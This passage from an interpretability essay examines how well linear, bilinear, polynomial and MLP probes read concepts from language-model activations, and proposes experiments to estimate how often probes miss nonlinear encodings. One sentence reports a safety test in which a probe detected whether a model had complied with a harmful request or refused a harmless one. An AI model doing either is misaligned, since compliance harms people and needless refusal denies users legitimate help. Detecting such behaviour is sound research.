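Lee and Kondor found much larger gains when the concept was a product by design. They took a subject and a verb from different English sentences and asked whether the two agreed in number. The answer depends on whether both are singular or both plural, so it is an XOR, up to sign. They reduced each word's activations to the scores of 30 linear probes, giving 60 scores per pair, and compared three ways of combining them:

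| Pythia model | Linear | All products of two scores | One learned product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70m | 0.733 | 0.819 | 0.901 |
| 160m | 0.740 | 0.855 | 0.930 |
| 410m | 0.755 | 0.872 | 0.955 |

The numbers are AUROCs. The last column is for a probe that multiplies two weighted sums of the scores and adds a linear part. The probe in the middle column can express the same function, but it has 1,891 coefficients and overfits. Its training AUROC was at least 0.995 for every model.

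Linear and bilinear probes on the raw activations did worst, scoring 20 to 32 points below the single learned product. The activations contained the needed information, and a bilinear probe can multiply any direction in one word's activations by any direction in the other's, so it could have expressed the product. Its shortfall must therefore come from training, either through overfitting or through failing to find the product. Labels for simple features removed most of the difficulty by specifying which directions to consider.

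Lee and Kondor's result is strong evidence about probes and weaker evidence about what networks encode. The two words came from different sentences, so no network had computed whether they agreed, and Lee and Kondor supplied the product themselves. They did the same in a safety test, where the concept was whether a model had either complied with a harmful request or refused a harmless one. The learned product reached an AUROC of 0.976, against 0.906 for a linear combination.

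Their case for polynomial probes is that a family of probes should not depend on the choice of coordinates at the last layer, since two models with the same outputs can differ there by an invertible linear map plus a shift. They prove that polynomials up to a fixed degree are the only families that meet this condition and are also finite-dimensional linear spaces. The linear-space requirement excludes MLPs of a fixed width, which also meet the first condition, because adding two of them may give a wider one. It also excludes the single-product probes that performed best.

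Complete polynomial probes also quickly become unwieldy as their degree increases. On 4,096 activations, a degree-two polynomial has about 8.4 million coefficients and a degree-three polynomial has about 11 billion. Restricting the probe to a few products keeps it small, but training then has to find the right directions, which is the original search problem.

### Concepts that a probe missed

Interventions can reveal information that a probe misses. *Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) uses function vectors, which make a language model perform a task when added to its activations. It tests 12 tasks on six models. In 10 of the 72 combinations, the vector worked but the answer was not readable through the logit lens, which applies the model's output layer to intermediate activations. An MLP probe recovered the answer in five of these cases. In the other five, neither the MLP nor any other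 decoder recovered it, although the function vector produced the right answer 46% to 90% of the time.

The paper concludes that the five cases closed by the MLP involve a nonlinear code. This does not follow, because the logit lens is only one linear probe, and the answer could lie along directions that the output layer does not use but a trained linear probe would find. The paper also tests a tuned lens, but it could only rescale and shift each activation. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) has a similar problem. It measures nonlinear encoding by how much an MLP correction improves on the model's own output layer, but the MLP could improve on it just by rotating a linear code to align with that layer.

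The five unread cases are more interesting, but they may not be hard encodings either. The probes read activations from runs without the function vector, and the model may compute the answer only after receiving that vector. The probes may also have failed because they were tested on inputs absent from their training set. In a task such as naming a country's capital, the correct answer for a new country would never have appeared as a training label.

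In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) trained language models on invented biographies. When each biography appeared in only one wording, the models could recite it but usually failed to answer questions about the person, even after training on questions about other people. Varying the wording and sentence order largely fixed this. Linear probes could read facts such as a person's employer from the activations over the name only if the training text had been varied.

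These probes were linear classifiers with a small adjustment to the input embeddings, so the experiment does not show whether a nonlinear probe would have done better. There is good reason to doubt it, because the biographies assigned facts at random and one person's employer gives no clue about another's. If the activations over a name merely identify the person, no probe can infer the employer of someone outside its training set. The fact is then in the model's weights, and only further computation by the model can retrieve it. Statistical query hardness would not explain this failure, because the activations would not contain the fact in any encoding.

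Researchers sometimes draw the opposite conclusion, that a concept is gone, from equally limited evidence. *When VLMs Destroy What They Know* concludes that CLIP loses spatial relations rather than encoding them nonlinearly, partly because an MLP gains so little at the last layer. But the MLP was unreliable in the same paper, scoring 0.218 on simple vectors that record which words a caption contains, while logistic regression scored 0.359. An MLP can imitate a linear classifier very closely, so training must have caused the difference. The MLP's small gain is therefore weak evidence, though the paper also supports its conclusion by probing the word that names the relation.

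### A preference for functions with low sensitivity

Some evidence about hard encodings does not depend on probes. The average sensitivity of a function of two-valued inputs is the number of inputs that would each change the output if flipped alone, averaged over all input settings. It is k for a k-way parity, but only about 8 for a majority vote of 101 inputs, because most votes are not close.

Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*, compared transformers with LSTMs. With random weights, transformers were more likely than LSTMs to compute low-sensitivity functions. Both kinds of network learned low-sensitivity functions first, but trained transformers ended up with less sensitive solutions. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, attribute this preference to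 the loss surface, where transformers that compute highly sensitive functions of long inputs occupy isolated points.

This makes parities of dozens of features unlikely to arise by default, but it is little evidence against smaller ones. A 4-way parity among 4,096 features has a sensitivity of 4, about half that of the majority vote, and is too hard for a typical probe to learn. Bhattamishra and colleagues found that transformers learn functions of a few inputs very well, even from noisy labels. The experiments also measure how a network's output depends on its input, so a hidden layer could still contain features whose parity matters in some contexts.

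### Counting the encodings that probes miss

A list of encodings found with probes cannot show how common unreadable ones are. If a network used 100 concepts and probes could read 80 of them, every concept in a survey of successful probes would be readable, and the other 20 would look like concepts the network doesn't have. Other methods can miss encodings too. Engels and colleagues looked for circles and other familiar shapes in plots, or applied tests to two dimensions at a time, so they could easily have missed a feature that needs ten dimensions at once.

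To estimate how many encodings probes miss, researchers need networks whose variables they know in advance. The formulas of Adler and colleagues are a start, because researchers control every feature and interaction in them. However, an OR of ANDs without negations correlates linearly with each of its inputs, so it is a poor test of hard encodings. A better set of tasks would also include parities of two to eight features, taught through intermediate steps so that the network can learn them. One group could train the networks and confirm by intervention which variables each layer uses. A second group would train probes on only the activations and labels, and the share of confirmed variables that these probes failed to read would directly estimate the miss rate.

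The tasks should include variables the network uses only in combination with others, since these may not become linear at any layer. They should also include variables the network does not use at all, to measure how often a probe succeeds without relying on the network's computation. Games such as Othello are convenient for this because the rules determine many properties of the board, only some of which matter for the next move.

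For language models, researchers can instead plant an encoding by choosing k features that linear probes read well and defining a new label as their product. They then train a probe on that label without specifying the features. Repeating this for different features and values of k shows how large a product the probe can find in real activations, where features have their actual frequencies and correlations. Researchers can run a small version of this test on Marks's statements, using prefix, negation and match. If the probe finds a planted product of two rare features but misses most products of three balanced ones, its successes elsewhere are weak evidence of how often the model forms encodings of the second kind.

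Interventions can provide a second, partly independent count. Suppose they identify 40 variables that affect a model's output, and probes can read 30 of those. The probes then have a detection rate of about 75%, if the 40 are typical. They may not be, since researchers usually use a probe to choose where to intervene. Researchers could reduce that dependence by first choosing pairs of inputs that differ in one known respect, then comparing the model's activations on each pair.
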